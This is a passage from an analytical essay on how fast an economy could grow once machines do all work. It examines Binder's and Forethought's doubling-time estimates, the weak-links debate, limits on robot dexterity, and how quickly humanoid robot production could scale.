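Oil is a bigger problem. Quadrupling the economy with today's methods would use up most of the remaining reserves, and burning coal instead would do catastrophic damage to the climate. So Binder also models an economy that runs entirely on electricity. With plants running around the clock, it grows at a rate of 0.45 a year on solar panels with four hours of battery storage, or 0.50 on nuclear power, and doubles in about a year and a half. He later agreed with a reader that four hours of storage isn't enough, which makes the solar figure optimistic.

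Construction delays matter more when everything else is growing quickly. In the two-industry example, if each new machine took six months to reach its workplace, the growth rate would fall from 0.9 to about 0.63. Binder assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla built one in Shanghai in 168 days, and the average delay is shorter than the construction time because materials that arrive late in a project are tied up for only part of it. With an average delay of two years for buildings and none for equipment, he still finds a growth rate of 0.49.

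After accounting for these delays and for costlier mining and energy, Binder gets a growth rate of 0.59 per year for plants running around the clock, which is a doubling time of 14 months. This rate seems too high for an economy without fossil fuels, because his rates for full electrification are below 0.59 even before he adds any delays.

People would also want to consume some of the output. In a standard model of how people choose between spending and saving, this cuts the growth rate to 0.32 a year, which gives a doubling time of 26 months. Binder thinks owners would save more than that, because countries and companies compete. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the output of the second after two years. Growth this fast also depends on demand for the output. One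 reader asked who would want so many goods while humans were still in charge, and another replied that an arms race can absorb any amount of production.

The result also holds outside the United States. Similar calculations for 16 rich countries, which use coarser tables and assume free labour, give an average of 0.54, ranging from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France. China, the world's largest manufacturer, is not included because Binder could not find reliable data.

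### Getting there from today's economy

These rates describe an economy that already has the robots and the right mix of industries. Building up to that point takes longer, and Binder first estimates how long with a simple model. Investors build a fully automated sector next to the existing economy, whose output stays at *Y* a year. They put a share *s* of that output into the automated sector each year, and the automated sector reinvests everything it makes. Its capital *K* therefore grows according to

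d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *sY*

If it starts with nothing, then after *t* years it has

*K* = (*sY*/*g*) × (exp(*gt*) − 1)

Let *k* be the amount of capital needed to produce one unit of output a year. The automated sector then produces as much as the old economy when *K* = *kY*. At that point total output has doubled, and solving for the time gives

*t* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + *gk*/*s*)

About 13% of US output goes into physical capital such as structures and equipment. With illustrative values of 0.6 for *g* and 3 for *k*, the first doubling takes 4.5 years if *s* is 13% and 12.5 years if *s* is 0.1%. Binder's own results are about 5 and 12 years. Cutting investment by a factor of 130 adds only eight years because most of the growth comes from machines building machines. Halving the investment share from 13% adds about one year, while halving *g* adds more than two.

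The formula assumes that investors can always buy what they need. In practice they would soon run short of machine tools, since the United States makes few of them compared with what rapid growth would require. Binder therefore also modelled the transition industry by industry, with the tables simplified to 71 industries. In this model, a planner chooses where to invest each year while people consume at least as much as they do today. Whatever the planner wants to make, the best plan over a long enough period is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to the final product at the end.

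Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts low. Utilities, which include electricity, are the slowest of the important industries because they are already large and power stations take a lot of capital to build. Their output first doubles in 2.4 years if plants run around the clock and in 4.3 years if plants keep today's hours. With construction delays and realistic saving, the first doubling takes four to five years in the cases Binder finds most plausible, and just under seven if delays average a year and people save only 30% of output. The second doubling is faster. With half-year delays and half of output saved, for example, the first takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3.

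In the version with plants running around the clock, the number of robots passes 20 million in about four years and reaches hundreds of millions in eight. Binder finds this path broadly similar to Epoch AI's estimates of robot production. If each robot did the work of four people, 20 million could replace 80 million workers, compared with the tens of millions that Cotra guesses today's AI population needs. So by this model, enough robots for the AI production stack could exist about four years after machines became able to do all the work. But the robots would also have to be in the right places, and the model covers only the United States, while the stack's mines and factories are spread across many countries.

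The transition model leaves out some ordinary reasons for delay. Real investors would not agree on a perfect plan, and the first automated building sites would probably be slow while robots learned the work. On the other hand, the model starts from the economy of 2017. Companies would probably have automated many factories before machines could do everything, so the build-out would start further along than the model assumes.

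### Better methods and faster energy

US companies chose their 2017 production methods to save on labour, which would be cheap in a robot economy. Binder therefore expects growth to be considerably faster once production methods change. Robots don't need offices or payroll departments. In an economy that doubles every year, building a machine that lasts thirty years also makes little sense if a cheaper one would last five.

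The third part of the series estimates how much such changes would add. It also looks at US tables going back to 1947, when factories used more workers but less equipment per unit of output. That mix would suit an economy where labour was cheap and equipment scarce. Together these changes give a central estimate for the growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. Binder is most confident about the savings on offices and services for human staff. The gains from short-lived equipment are more speculative, because they depend on how cheaply engineers could build each type of machine.

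In the fourth part, Binder estimates how quickly an energy system could reproduce itself after decades of engineering progress. Today's solar farms take about a year or more to produce the energy used to build them. Binder sketches a solar grid made from very thin panels that only have to last a year. Even with storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, this grid could produce the energy used to build it in about ten days. Once he counts the factories and the delays in moving materials, the shortest doubling time is between about ten days and a month.

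This limit applies only to energy, so it doesn't show that a whole economy could double in a month. The design uses a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. Binder thinks that complicated products such as chips, robots and vehicles might be harder to speed up.

### Forethought's estimate, and what might come before robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, also estimates a doubling time of about a year. It divides the process into three successive stages: AI-directed human labour, in which people follow an AI's real-time instructions; fully autonomous robot factories; and nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build things. Davidson and Hadshar call the note rough and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

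The note estimates that AI direction might raise physical output about tenfold before robots replace anyone. Better instructions could make the average worker about twice as productive, and better planning could make the average firm about three times as productive. Output could double again if office workers moved into manual jobs after AI took over their old ones. Multiplying these gains gives a twelvefold increase, which the note rounds down to about ten.

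The tenfold figure looks generous. To make ten times as much steel, factories would need more furnaces, ore and electricity, not just better-organised workers. The threefold gain for firms comes from comparing the best firms with the average, but the best may have advantages that AI can't copy. In the third part of his series, Binder cites data showing that a US plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more from its inputs than the average plant, and he assumes that AI could close about a third of the gap. The two measures differ, since a firm can produce more per worker simply by having more machines. Still, his figure suggests a much smaller gain from better management.

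One of Forethought's two calculations for autonomous factories starts with US manufacturing in 2022, which produced $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. The note prints both figures as billions, but that must be a mistake, because Binder's data put the private capital stock of the whole US economy at about $27 trillion. The mistake doesn't affect the ratio. Dividing capital by annual output gives about two years for factories to produce their own value. If they continuously reinvested their output, their doubling time would be about 17 months. Davidson and Hadshar then allow for AI running the factories two to four times more productively, which brings their estimate to a year or less.

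The other calculation estimates how long a robot takes to pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and matched the most productive people might do six times as much work, worth $240,000. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would earn that back in five months. But the price of a robot covers only a small part of the factory that made it, and doubling the number of robots every five months would require new factories within weeks. For this reason, Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to between one and two years. They then lower it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost. They put less weight on this method than on the other.

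The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates assume that machines can do everything and both compare output with capital. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting that comparison. Davidson and Hadshar also conclude, more cautiously, that the first doublings would probably take a few years. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, though solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years.

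They expect growth to speed up as manufacturers gain experience. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, they think the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. As a simplified example, if the first three doublings took a year each and the next three took half a year each, there would be 64 times as many robots after four and a half years. They suggest that doubling times might eventually fall to days or weeks, based on how quickly fruit flies and rats multiply. These animals show that physics allows complex things to copy themselves quickly, but a robot economy would also have to make chips and steel, which animals don't.

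### Whether chips would hold everything back

An AI population can't grow without chips, and chip production may be among the hardest kinds to scale up. A reader of the first part of Binder's series suspected that doubling the production of cutting-edge chips every year would be the main bottleneck, but still expected fast growth overall. Binder answered that chip factories are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so if they take longer to build, the economy can make up for the delay by having more of them.

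The reader was not convinced that more spending could rapidly expand an industry as complex as chipmaking, where the waits for equipment are so long. Perhaps chips would run short after the fourth doubling instead of the first. Binder asked whether this concern applied to all chips or only to the most advanced, since it might be easier to build more factories for older types.

An input that accounts for a small share of spending can still limit the growth of the whole economy. Suppose chip production could double only every three years while everything else could double every year. After six years, the economy could use 64 times as many chips but would make only four times as many. Unless AI systems learned to do more with each chip, their number would end up growing only as fast as chip production.

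How soon this happened would depend on how much computing each AI worker needs. At Binder's central estimate, replacing 130 million people would take a million servers, or eight million AI chips. If each AI worker needed 100 times as much computing, replacing them would take 800 million chips, and the timing would depend far more on the size of the chip industry.

The tables can't settle this. *The AI Industrial Explosion* divides output into 398 industries but has figures for equipment and buildings for only about 70 broader groups, so it gives each industry the average of its group. A chip factory therefore counts as needing as much capital per dollar of output as the average for the electronics industry. Binder later gave each industry its own construction delay, with extra time to get chip factories working properly, and the overall growth rate hardly changed. But that version still assumes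 that builders know how to make a new chip factory work. If Lee is right about tacit knowledge, learning how may take longer than any other step.

### Weak links

Many economists expect much slower growth, largely because they think the tasks machines can't do will hold back the rest. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls these tasks weak links. In its model, every task is essential, so an unlimited amount of one can't make up for a shortage of another.

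The key number is the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily more of one task can replace another. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which means not very easily. If machines became infinitely good at tasks that account for a share *c* of the economy's costs, output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − *c*)) to the power *σ*/(1 − *σ*)

Software is about 2% of the US economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. Mental work might account for a third of the economy, and unlimited amounts of it would raise output by less than a fifth, because the other two-thirds of the work would still limit production.

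If machines could never do 5% of tasks but were infinitely good at the other 95%, the same formula gives an increase in output of about 3.6 times. After that, the economy could grow only as fast as people got better at their remaining jobs, which Jones and Tonetti assume is about 0.5% a year.

Binder gets a very different answer for the same situation. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone who had lost the other 19 tasks could move to the remaining one. The formula above assumes that workers stay in their original tasks. If workers began evenly spread across all tasks and then moved into the last 5%, each of those tasks would have 20 times as many workers. With *σ* at 0.3, total output could then rise about 72-fold (20 times 3.6).

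Neither calculation is realistic on its own, because a laid-off accountant can't immediately install a lithography machine, and machines would not be infinitely good at everything else. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already did 81% of tasks in the United States by 2023, so cutting people's share from 19% to 5% would give each remaining task only about four times as many workers. Even so, people moving to the remaining tasks would weaken the bottleneck considerably, at least until they had all moved.

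In their full simulation of the future, Jones and Tonetti do let workers move between tasks. Growth speeds up only slowly because machines take over tasks one after another. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be without any acceleration. If machines across the whole economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and eventually do every task, growth passes 6% by 2030 and incomes become infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible, but the model produces it because nothing in the model limits growth once machines do every task.

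So Jones and Tonetti disagree with Binder about how soon an economy without human workers could exist, but not really about what would happen in one. *The AI Industrial Explosion* likewise argues that anyone who forecasts slow growth is implicitly forecasting that full automation won't happen.

The simulated dates are fragile. Jones and Tonetti describe their paper as preliminary, and they estimated the past speed of automation by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines in US private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT's figures suggest, that minimum would drop to 0.1 points.

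Others reject the assumption that progress will resemble the past. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about growth to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to Jones and Tonetti's paper, forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in that paper's fastest scenario. The forecast is higher mainly because it has automation coming sooner. The economy would double in 2.6 years at 30% annual growth and in 5.7 years at 13%.

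The two sides also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti consider the value of everything an economy produces, so their examples of lasting weak links include running a kindergarten, comforting a patient with dementia and playing professional sport. Binder counts physical output, which could double in an economy of mines and factories without any kindergartens. Another of Jones and Tonetti's examples, rewiring an old building, is closer to work the AI production stack would need.

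Self-sufficiency depends on whether any weak links remain in the AI production stack. An economy could grow 20-fold and still fail Cotra's test because of a single weak link. Binder expects that somebody would have worked out how to automate the remaining tasks by then, but this is a guess about technology that can't be tested with his growth model.

Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the large economic gains from AI but could bring some risks forward, since breaking one link can damage the whole chain. An AI that was superhuman only at programming might add little to growth, but somebody could use it to attack the financial system. AI could therefore be dangerous even if progress towards a robot economy is slow.

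The person who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder's analyses showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was. Binder writes that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. If machines could do all the work starting in one of those years, energy output would complete its first doubling around 2035 or 2055, based on his usual estimate of four to five years.

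## What robots can do now and how fast more could be built

Binder's growth models start with robots that can do any physical job, and today's general-purpose robots are a long way from that. They can be fairly reliable at tasks they have practised but usually fail at unfamiliar ones. Researchers disagree about whether better software would fix this or whether robots also need better hands and sturdier parts. Mass production will probably have to wait until the problem is solved, because few companies would buy millions of machines that can't do useful work.

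### Tests on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

A general-purpose robot runs on a control model, software that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Most humanoids still learn in simulators or from people who steer them remotely, according to Scientific American. Researchers then test how well the model does the tasks it trained on and how much of that skill carries over to other tasks and places.

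*LocoManiLab* (2026) compared twelve control models for humanoids on tasks that require both walking and handling objects. Each model had 20 trials at each task it had trained on, and 10 at each unfamiliar task or in each unfamiliar setting. XR-1 did best on unfamiliar tasks, succeeding in 25.2% of trials, compared with 80.2% on tasks it had trained on. In unfamiliar settings, the best model succeeded in 15.5% of trials on average.

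Some models that were about equally good at single actions got different results on tasks that combined several. Long tasks are hard because errors add up. A robot that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish a five-step job only about a third of the time, unless it can notice its mistakes and recover.

*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested several models on tasks that require everyday common sense and that they had not been trained on. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. The models had trouble finding a workable grip on objects, and almost always failed when they had to judge what the space around them allowed them to do. They mostly failed in the same ways despite their different designs, so switching from one to another would not have helped much.

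Robot evaluations typically use fewer than 15 trials at a time, according to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026). If a robot succeeds in 3 out of 10 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The paper's own experiments used more than 700 real-world trials for each of three tasks, enough to narrow the range for a 30% success rate to about 27% to 33%. *LocoManiLab*'s averages are more precise than a single 10-trial result because they combine many tasks.

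Few laboratories run that many trials because each one occupies a robot and often a person. *X2Real* (2026) explains that the person has to arrange the objects, watch for danger, decide whether the robot succeeded and put everything back. Simulators are cheaper, but their images and physics don't quite match the real world. Laboratories also use different robots, which makes their results hard to compare. *RoboArena* (2025) avoids this problem by having many institutions test models on the same equipment, an arm with a two-finger gripper. This works well for comparing control models, but it can't show whether a robot needs better hands.

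Companies may have better models than the ones in these tests, and one round of tests doesn't show how fast the models are improving. In her debate with Lee, Cotra mentioned Google DeepMind's videos of robots adjusting to small changes in their surroundings. She expected that technology to improve meaningfully within a couple of years, and said she would forecast a later date for self-sufficiency through robots if it stagnated.

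### A humanoid in a car factory

A factory can make a robot's job much easier by giving it the same task in the same place all day. Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, tried this at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Xpert.Digital, an industry blog, reports that over eleven months the company's Figure 02 robot worked for more than 1,250 hours, loaded over 90,000 sheet metal parts and helped build more than 30,000 cars. It had to place each part to within five millimetres in under two seconds.

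These figures are company claims, not independent measurements. They work out to about 26 hours of work a week and one part every 50 seconds. If they are accurate, a humanoid can do one repetitive job on a working production line for months. But the totals don't show how often people had to step in, what the robot cost to run or which of its parts wore out.

At that pace, even a robot that succeeded 99% of the time would fail about once every 80 minutes. A robot with XR-1's success rate on familiar tasks would fail 14 times an hour and need someone standing next to it.

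Lee expects firms to leave this kind of job to people. He argues that for most tasks a simpler robot is already cheaper, more durable and easier to repair than a humanoid, and only needs a person to bring it a box of parts. If humanoids could do these leftover jobs cheaply, they would remove some of the last human tasks in the AI production stack, so Lee says a rapid rise in their numbers would be a sign that he was wrong.

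McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* predicts that full-scale deployment is years away, partly because existing safety guidelines focus on robot arms and companies want humanoids to work alongside people without fences. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, was more optimistic in March 2025, telling journalists that humanoids would be widely useful within a few years, and in less than five.

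### Brooks's argument about touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks it will take much longer. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 essay, he predicts that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. He has built humanoids since 1992, and his companies have sold thousands of robots to factories. Both he and Huang have a commercial interest in the answer, since Nvidia sells chips for robots and Brooks's current company makes wheeled warehouse robots. Investors have asked him why the company bothers making them when humanoids are about to take over the work.

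Brooks points out that robot hands have changed little in sixty years. The most common is still the gripper with two parallel fingers, which engineers developed in the mid-1960s. Many laboratories have built hands with jointed fingers, but he says none has been strong and durable enough for industrial work. Videos may show such a hand doing one task well, but the skill doesn't carry over to other tasks.

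Human hands have a far better sense of touch than robot hands. Each has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, and others detect pressure or stretching. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she fumbles, drops matches and takes four times as long.

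Companies hope robots can learn dexterity from data, as language models learned to write. Figure and Tesla have said they will train humanoids on videos of people using their hands. Brooks replies that earlier successes of machine learning started with the right kind of data. Telephone engineers had spent decades working out which parts of a sound people need to understand speech, and cameras already captured what people need to recognise a picture. Nobody has developed equivalent technology for recording, transmitting and replaying touch. A video shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or what they feel.

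Recording a person who operates a robot remotely doesn't solve this. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who describes people repeating a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times while a neural network learns to copy it. The operator usually can't feel the forces on the robot's wrists, has little control over individual fingers and gets no sense of touch. Holson guesses that the resulting robots are accurate to one to three centimetres, which is good enough for folding towels. The BMW job required more precision, although the robot only had to learn one kind of movement.

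Some laboratories are already collecting better data. Brooks describes a glove from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT with a robot hand attached. The robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements while sensors record what it touches, and the wearer feels some of the force on the robot hand's joints. Brooks calls this a step beyond video, but a long way from capturing everything a person feels. He also suspects that robots are learning the wrong thing, because today's models usually map what the robot senses now to what it does next, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

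One reader of the essay objected that a woman born without a sense of touch has a job. Brooks answered that she works as a law clerk, and that videos show her using her hands very differently from other people. She couldn't do the factory and nursing jobs that humanoid companies say their robots will take over. Another reader suggested replacing touch with other sensors, as Collier did in Cotra and Lee's debate when she noted that self-driving cars add radar and lidar to their cameras. Brooks said he didn't object to such solutions, and was arguing that ordinary video alone would not be enough.

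Brooks's argument about video supports only part of his prediction. If he is right about video, Figure and Tesla may waste a lot of money, but another company could add touch sensors and start recording. He expects that research to take years, and turning laboratory demonstrations into useful products to take years more. He bases this estimate on how slowly he has seen robotics progress.

Language models learned to write well from text. A third reader recalled that sceptics once thought a machine could not master language this way, because words refer to things it has never seen or felt. But the same reader noted that the models learned from an enormous amount of internet text, and there is no comparable collection of recorded hand movements.

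The match videos also show that a person with numb fingertips can still do the task, just much more slowly. A robot working around the clock could be four times slower than a full-time employee and still do slightly more in a year. When a reader asked whether robots needed to match human speed, Brooks said that speed wasn't his concern. He doubts that current methods can teach robots these tasks at all.

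### Simple hands under good control

Binder argues that robots are limited by how well they are controlled rather than by their hardware. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. They have also built underwater structures with remote-controlled submersibles and performed surgery through machines. These machines could do skilled work because a person controlled them. If AI could control them equally well, he argues, general-purpose machines would be worth building.

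Binder's other example is the split-hook prosthesis, which has two rigid fingers that open and close with a cable and have no sense of touch. Amputees have used it to farm and weld. He thinks today's robot hands are better than this, and that AI systems would have the patience to work around the hands' limits.

These examples make it hard to argue that physical work in general requires a human hand, but they don't show that simple hands can do every job in the AI production stack. Employers could accept slow work from remote manipulators because they used them where people couldn't go. Someone with a prosthetic hook also has a human arm and often another hand, and may feel some of the hook's grip through the cable. Brooks notes that many people without arms live full lives but couldn't do most factory jobs unless someone reorganised the work.

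Binder expects robots' owners to reorganise production. It requires dexterity today because engineers designed it for people with hands, and a robot could have a drill mounted directly on its arm instead of picking one up. Brooks disputes the claim that humanoids can take over existing jobs without any changes. He expects that in fifteen years there will be plenty of robots that people still call humanoids, many of them with wheels or two-finger grippers. Brooks and Binder could therefore both be right if robots did most physical work in places built for robots. But redesigning the world's mines and factories would take time, and some tasks would need people until it was done.

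The test results support Cotra's view that control is the bigger obstacle, at least for now. A robot has the same hands on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, so unless *LocoManiLab*'s unfamiliar tasks were also physically harder, most of XR-1's drop from 80.2% to 25.2% must come from its control model. Better control might still not be enough for delicate work. A fairer test of the body would be to have a skilled person remotely operate the same robot on the tasks its control model fails. If the person could do a task, the control model was the problem. The remaining tasks would need better hands, better sensors or a different design.

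Cotra wants to know why robots don't have good hands. If a company could build an excellent hand for $100 million, the problem would be cost, which tends to fall as production grows. If nobody could build one at any price, Brooks's timetable would look more realistic. *The AI Industrial Explosion* concedes that current humanoids may lack both dexterity and intelligence, but argues that advanced AI would make these problems straightforward to solve. This assumes AI can design better hardware quickly, which nobody has yet demonstrated for hands.

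### Falls, batteries and repairs

A robot with good hands also has to stay upright and keep working. Humanoids balance by using powerful motors to correct any wobble, and if one falls, its legs can swing hard enough to injure someone. Doubling a robot's height makes it about eight times as heavy, and Brooks estimates that the energy in its movements rises at least as much. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size humanoid while it walks.

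A commenter from Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid called Digit, replied that factories already keep many robots in separate areas away from people. The company had a two-year plan for a robot that could safely leave its enclosure in an industrial setting. Brooks told readers not to expect this soon. Danger to people could delay the stage when robots and people have to share a workplace, though it would not stop humanoids from later running a mine with nobody in it. Even in an empty mine, a fall can break a robot.

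Lee is more worried about durability. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. He imagines a prototype that could look impressive in a video but be useless to a business, because it costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days. He suspects that matching the body might even require a different kind of technology, much as aeroplanes outperform birds in many ways but can't land on a branch.

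The more a robot costs, the longer it has to last to pay for itself. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot does about $5,000 worth of work a week. If it wore out after one week, its owner would lose $25,000, but if it lasted a year, it would earn more than eight times its cost. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* says humanoids cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, although the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500. At $5,000 of work a week, a $200,000 robot would have to last 40 weeks to earn back its price.

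Those figures are for a robot that works around the clock at human speed. If it couldn't swap batteries and had to charge for two hours after every two hours of work, it would take twice as long to pay for itself. If it also worked at half the speed of a person, it would take four times as long, or about three years for the $200,000 model. The 1,250 hours at BMW equal 52 days of non-stop work, so even that pilot is little evidence of whether a humanoid could last three years.

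Repairs would also use up robot labour. If robots needed one hour of repair for every ten hours they worked, a tenth of their labour would go into fixing robots, and at one hour of repair for every hour of work, all of it would.

Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate growth in robot production if it were doubling every year and robot bodies were as good as human ones. Lee agreed that costs fall quite predictably once mass production begins. He thought it would be much harder to predict when robots would become reliable enough for that trend to matter.

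### Robots in factories today

Most industrial robots are nothing like humanoids. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), a record 5 million industrial robots were in use in 2025, up 9% from the year before. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots, but the total rose by only about 410,000, so roughly 190,000 older ones must have gone out of use. At 9% a year, the total would double in eight years.

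China installed 354,000 of the new robots, or 59%, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Chinese companies supplied 55% of these. The United States installed 38,400 and Japan 36,200, according to ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026). The federation expects worldwide installations to grow about 7% a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, so it isn't forecasting anything like an industrial explosion.

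The federation's totals cover industrial robots, so they don't show how many general-purpose humanoids exist. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI by Denain and Rivière (2026), estimates how many robots of each type manufacturers made in 2025.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, based on 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
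| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Denain and Rivière warn against relying on the rapid growth in humanoid production. Doubling output is much easier from a few thousand robots than from a few million, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work. If output kept doubling every six months, factories would be making around 75 million humanoids a year by 2031. Four-legged robots are a better guide, since companies use them for inspection and security.

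### How quickly production could grow

Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work and demand surged. They compare this with wars, when governments needed far more of some product than industry was making. The table shows the factor by which annual output grew each year before and after demand rose. The last column divides the factor after the rise by the factor before it.

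| Case | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

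They take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases, leaving out the highest, rubber, and the lowest, drones. Applying this range to robots gives doubling times of 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and 10 to 16 months for mature types (arms, wheeled robots and drones). The 10 to 16 months looks a little optimistic for arms, whose output grows by about 9% a year. Multiplying 1.09 by 1.4 gives growth of about 52% a year, a doubling time of nearly 20 months.

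Denain and Rivière imagine a surge in demand for humanoid robots at the end of 2027, when output has reached about 200,000 a year. Three years of growth at wartime rates would raise output to between 10 and 30 million a year. Actual growth could be faster, because robots that could replace manual workers might be worth far more to their makers than tanks were. It could also be slower, because governments at war can order whole industries to change what they make.

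Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory would take 6 to 9 months to build in China if money were no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. They estimate that converting an existing car factory in the United States could take 6 to 10 months. They also estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

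The floor space estimate is uncertain because it depends on how many humanoids an Agility factory will make. Agility plans to make 10,000 a year there, and Denain and Rivière assume 6,000, but the factory currently makes only 150 to 500. At that rate, 10 million humanoids would take 12 to 40 times as much space as they estimate. Their assumption is still reasonable for a mature factory, because car plants make a similar number of vehicles per square foot.

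Parts limit robot production more than buildings do. A motor spins quickly but with little force, so each major joint needs a reducer, a set of precise gears that trades speed for force. The humanoid in the study uses six reducers of one type and four of another. The world makes about 3 million of the first type and 2 million of the second each year, enough of each for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry used any. Torque sensors would run out at 1.25 million humanoids, while cameras and batteries would not limit production.

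Reducers are easier to make than chips because they don't need clean rooms and their tolerances are in micrometres instead of nanometres. Denain and Rivière expect existing plans to raise output enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030. With a surge in demand, reducer output might grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million. But they assume a humanoid with fairly simple hands. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand, and hands like that could triple the number of reducers per robot. If Brooks is right that robots need much better hands, the robots will also be harder to make in large numbers.

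Taking factories and parts together, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* cites their study for 5 to 15 million a year and a doubling time of 10 to 16 months. Both figures are in the study, but 15 million is the upper limit for reducers, well above the range Denain and Rivière find plausible overall. Binder notes that the doubling time applies to mature types of robot, not to humanoids.

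Binder uses the study to check his own model, in which the number of robots passes 20 million about four years after machines can do all the work. If output of humanoids grew steadily from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to between 5 and 10 million a year at the end of 2030, and then doubled over the next year, factories would have made roughly 12 to 22 million by the end of 2031. The total would be lower if companies spent most of 2028 building factories, as Denain and Rivière expect. Binder's 20 million is possible on their figures, but near the top of the range.

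The study assumes that people build and run the factories. If humanoids could do that work, or if AI systems managed it much better than people do, production might grow faster after the first few years. The dates also depend on robots becoming useful enough by the end of 2027 to cause the surge. If that took until 2035, the surge would start eight years later, though probably from a higher level of output.

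### How long it would take to reach 100 million

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid that can really replace a person to 100 million or a billion reliable ones. The lower number is easy to check. Let *P* be the number of robots that factories make each year at the start, *T* the doubling time in years, and *L* the number of years each robot lasts. If output keeps growing at the same rate, the number of working robots after *t* years is

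*N* = (*PT*/0.693) × 2^(*t*/*T*) × (1 − 2^(−*L*/*T*))

The last part of the formula removes worn-out robots. If production starts at 200,000 robots a year and doubles annually, and each robot lasts ten years, there will be 100 million working robots after 8.4 years. If each robot lasts only one year, half of all the robots ever made will have worn out, so production has to double once more and reaching 100 million takes 9.4 years.

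| Doubling time | Robots last ten years | Robots last one year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.7 years | 4.9 years |
| 1 year | 8.4 years | 9.4 years |
| 16 months | 10.7 years | 12.4 years |
| 3 years | 21 years | 27 years |

Durability makes little difference when production is growing quickly, because most of the robots are new anyway, but it greatly affects how many robots the factories have to produce. If production doubled every year, factories would be making 69 million robots a year when the number in use reached 100 million if each robot lasted ten years, and 139 million a year if each lasted one year. Keeping the number at 100 million would then take 10 million new robots a year if they lasted ten years, and 100 million if they lasted one.

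How long robots last matters even more if production stops growing. Suppose a shortage of reducers limited output to 15 million humanoids a year. If each robot lasted ten years, the number in use would still reach 100 million after about eleven and a half years. If each lasted only one year, the number would never exceed 15 million, because every new robot would replace one that had worn out. Even 15 million might be enough to run the AI production stack if each did the work of four people, but a large share of them would be making their own replacements.

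## How long past automation took, and the case for decades

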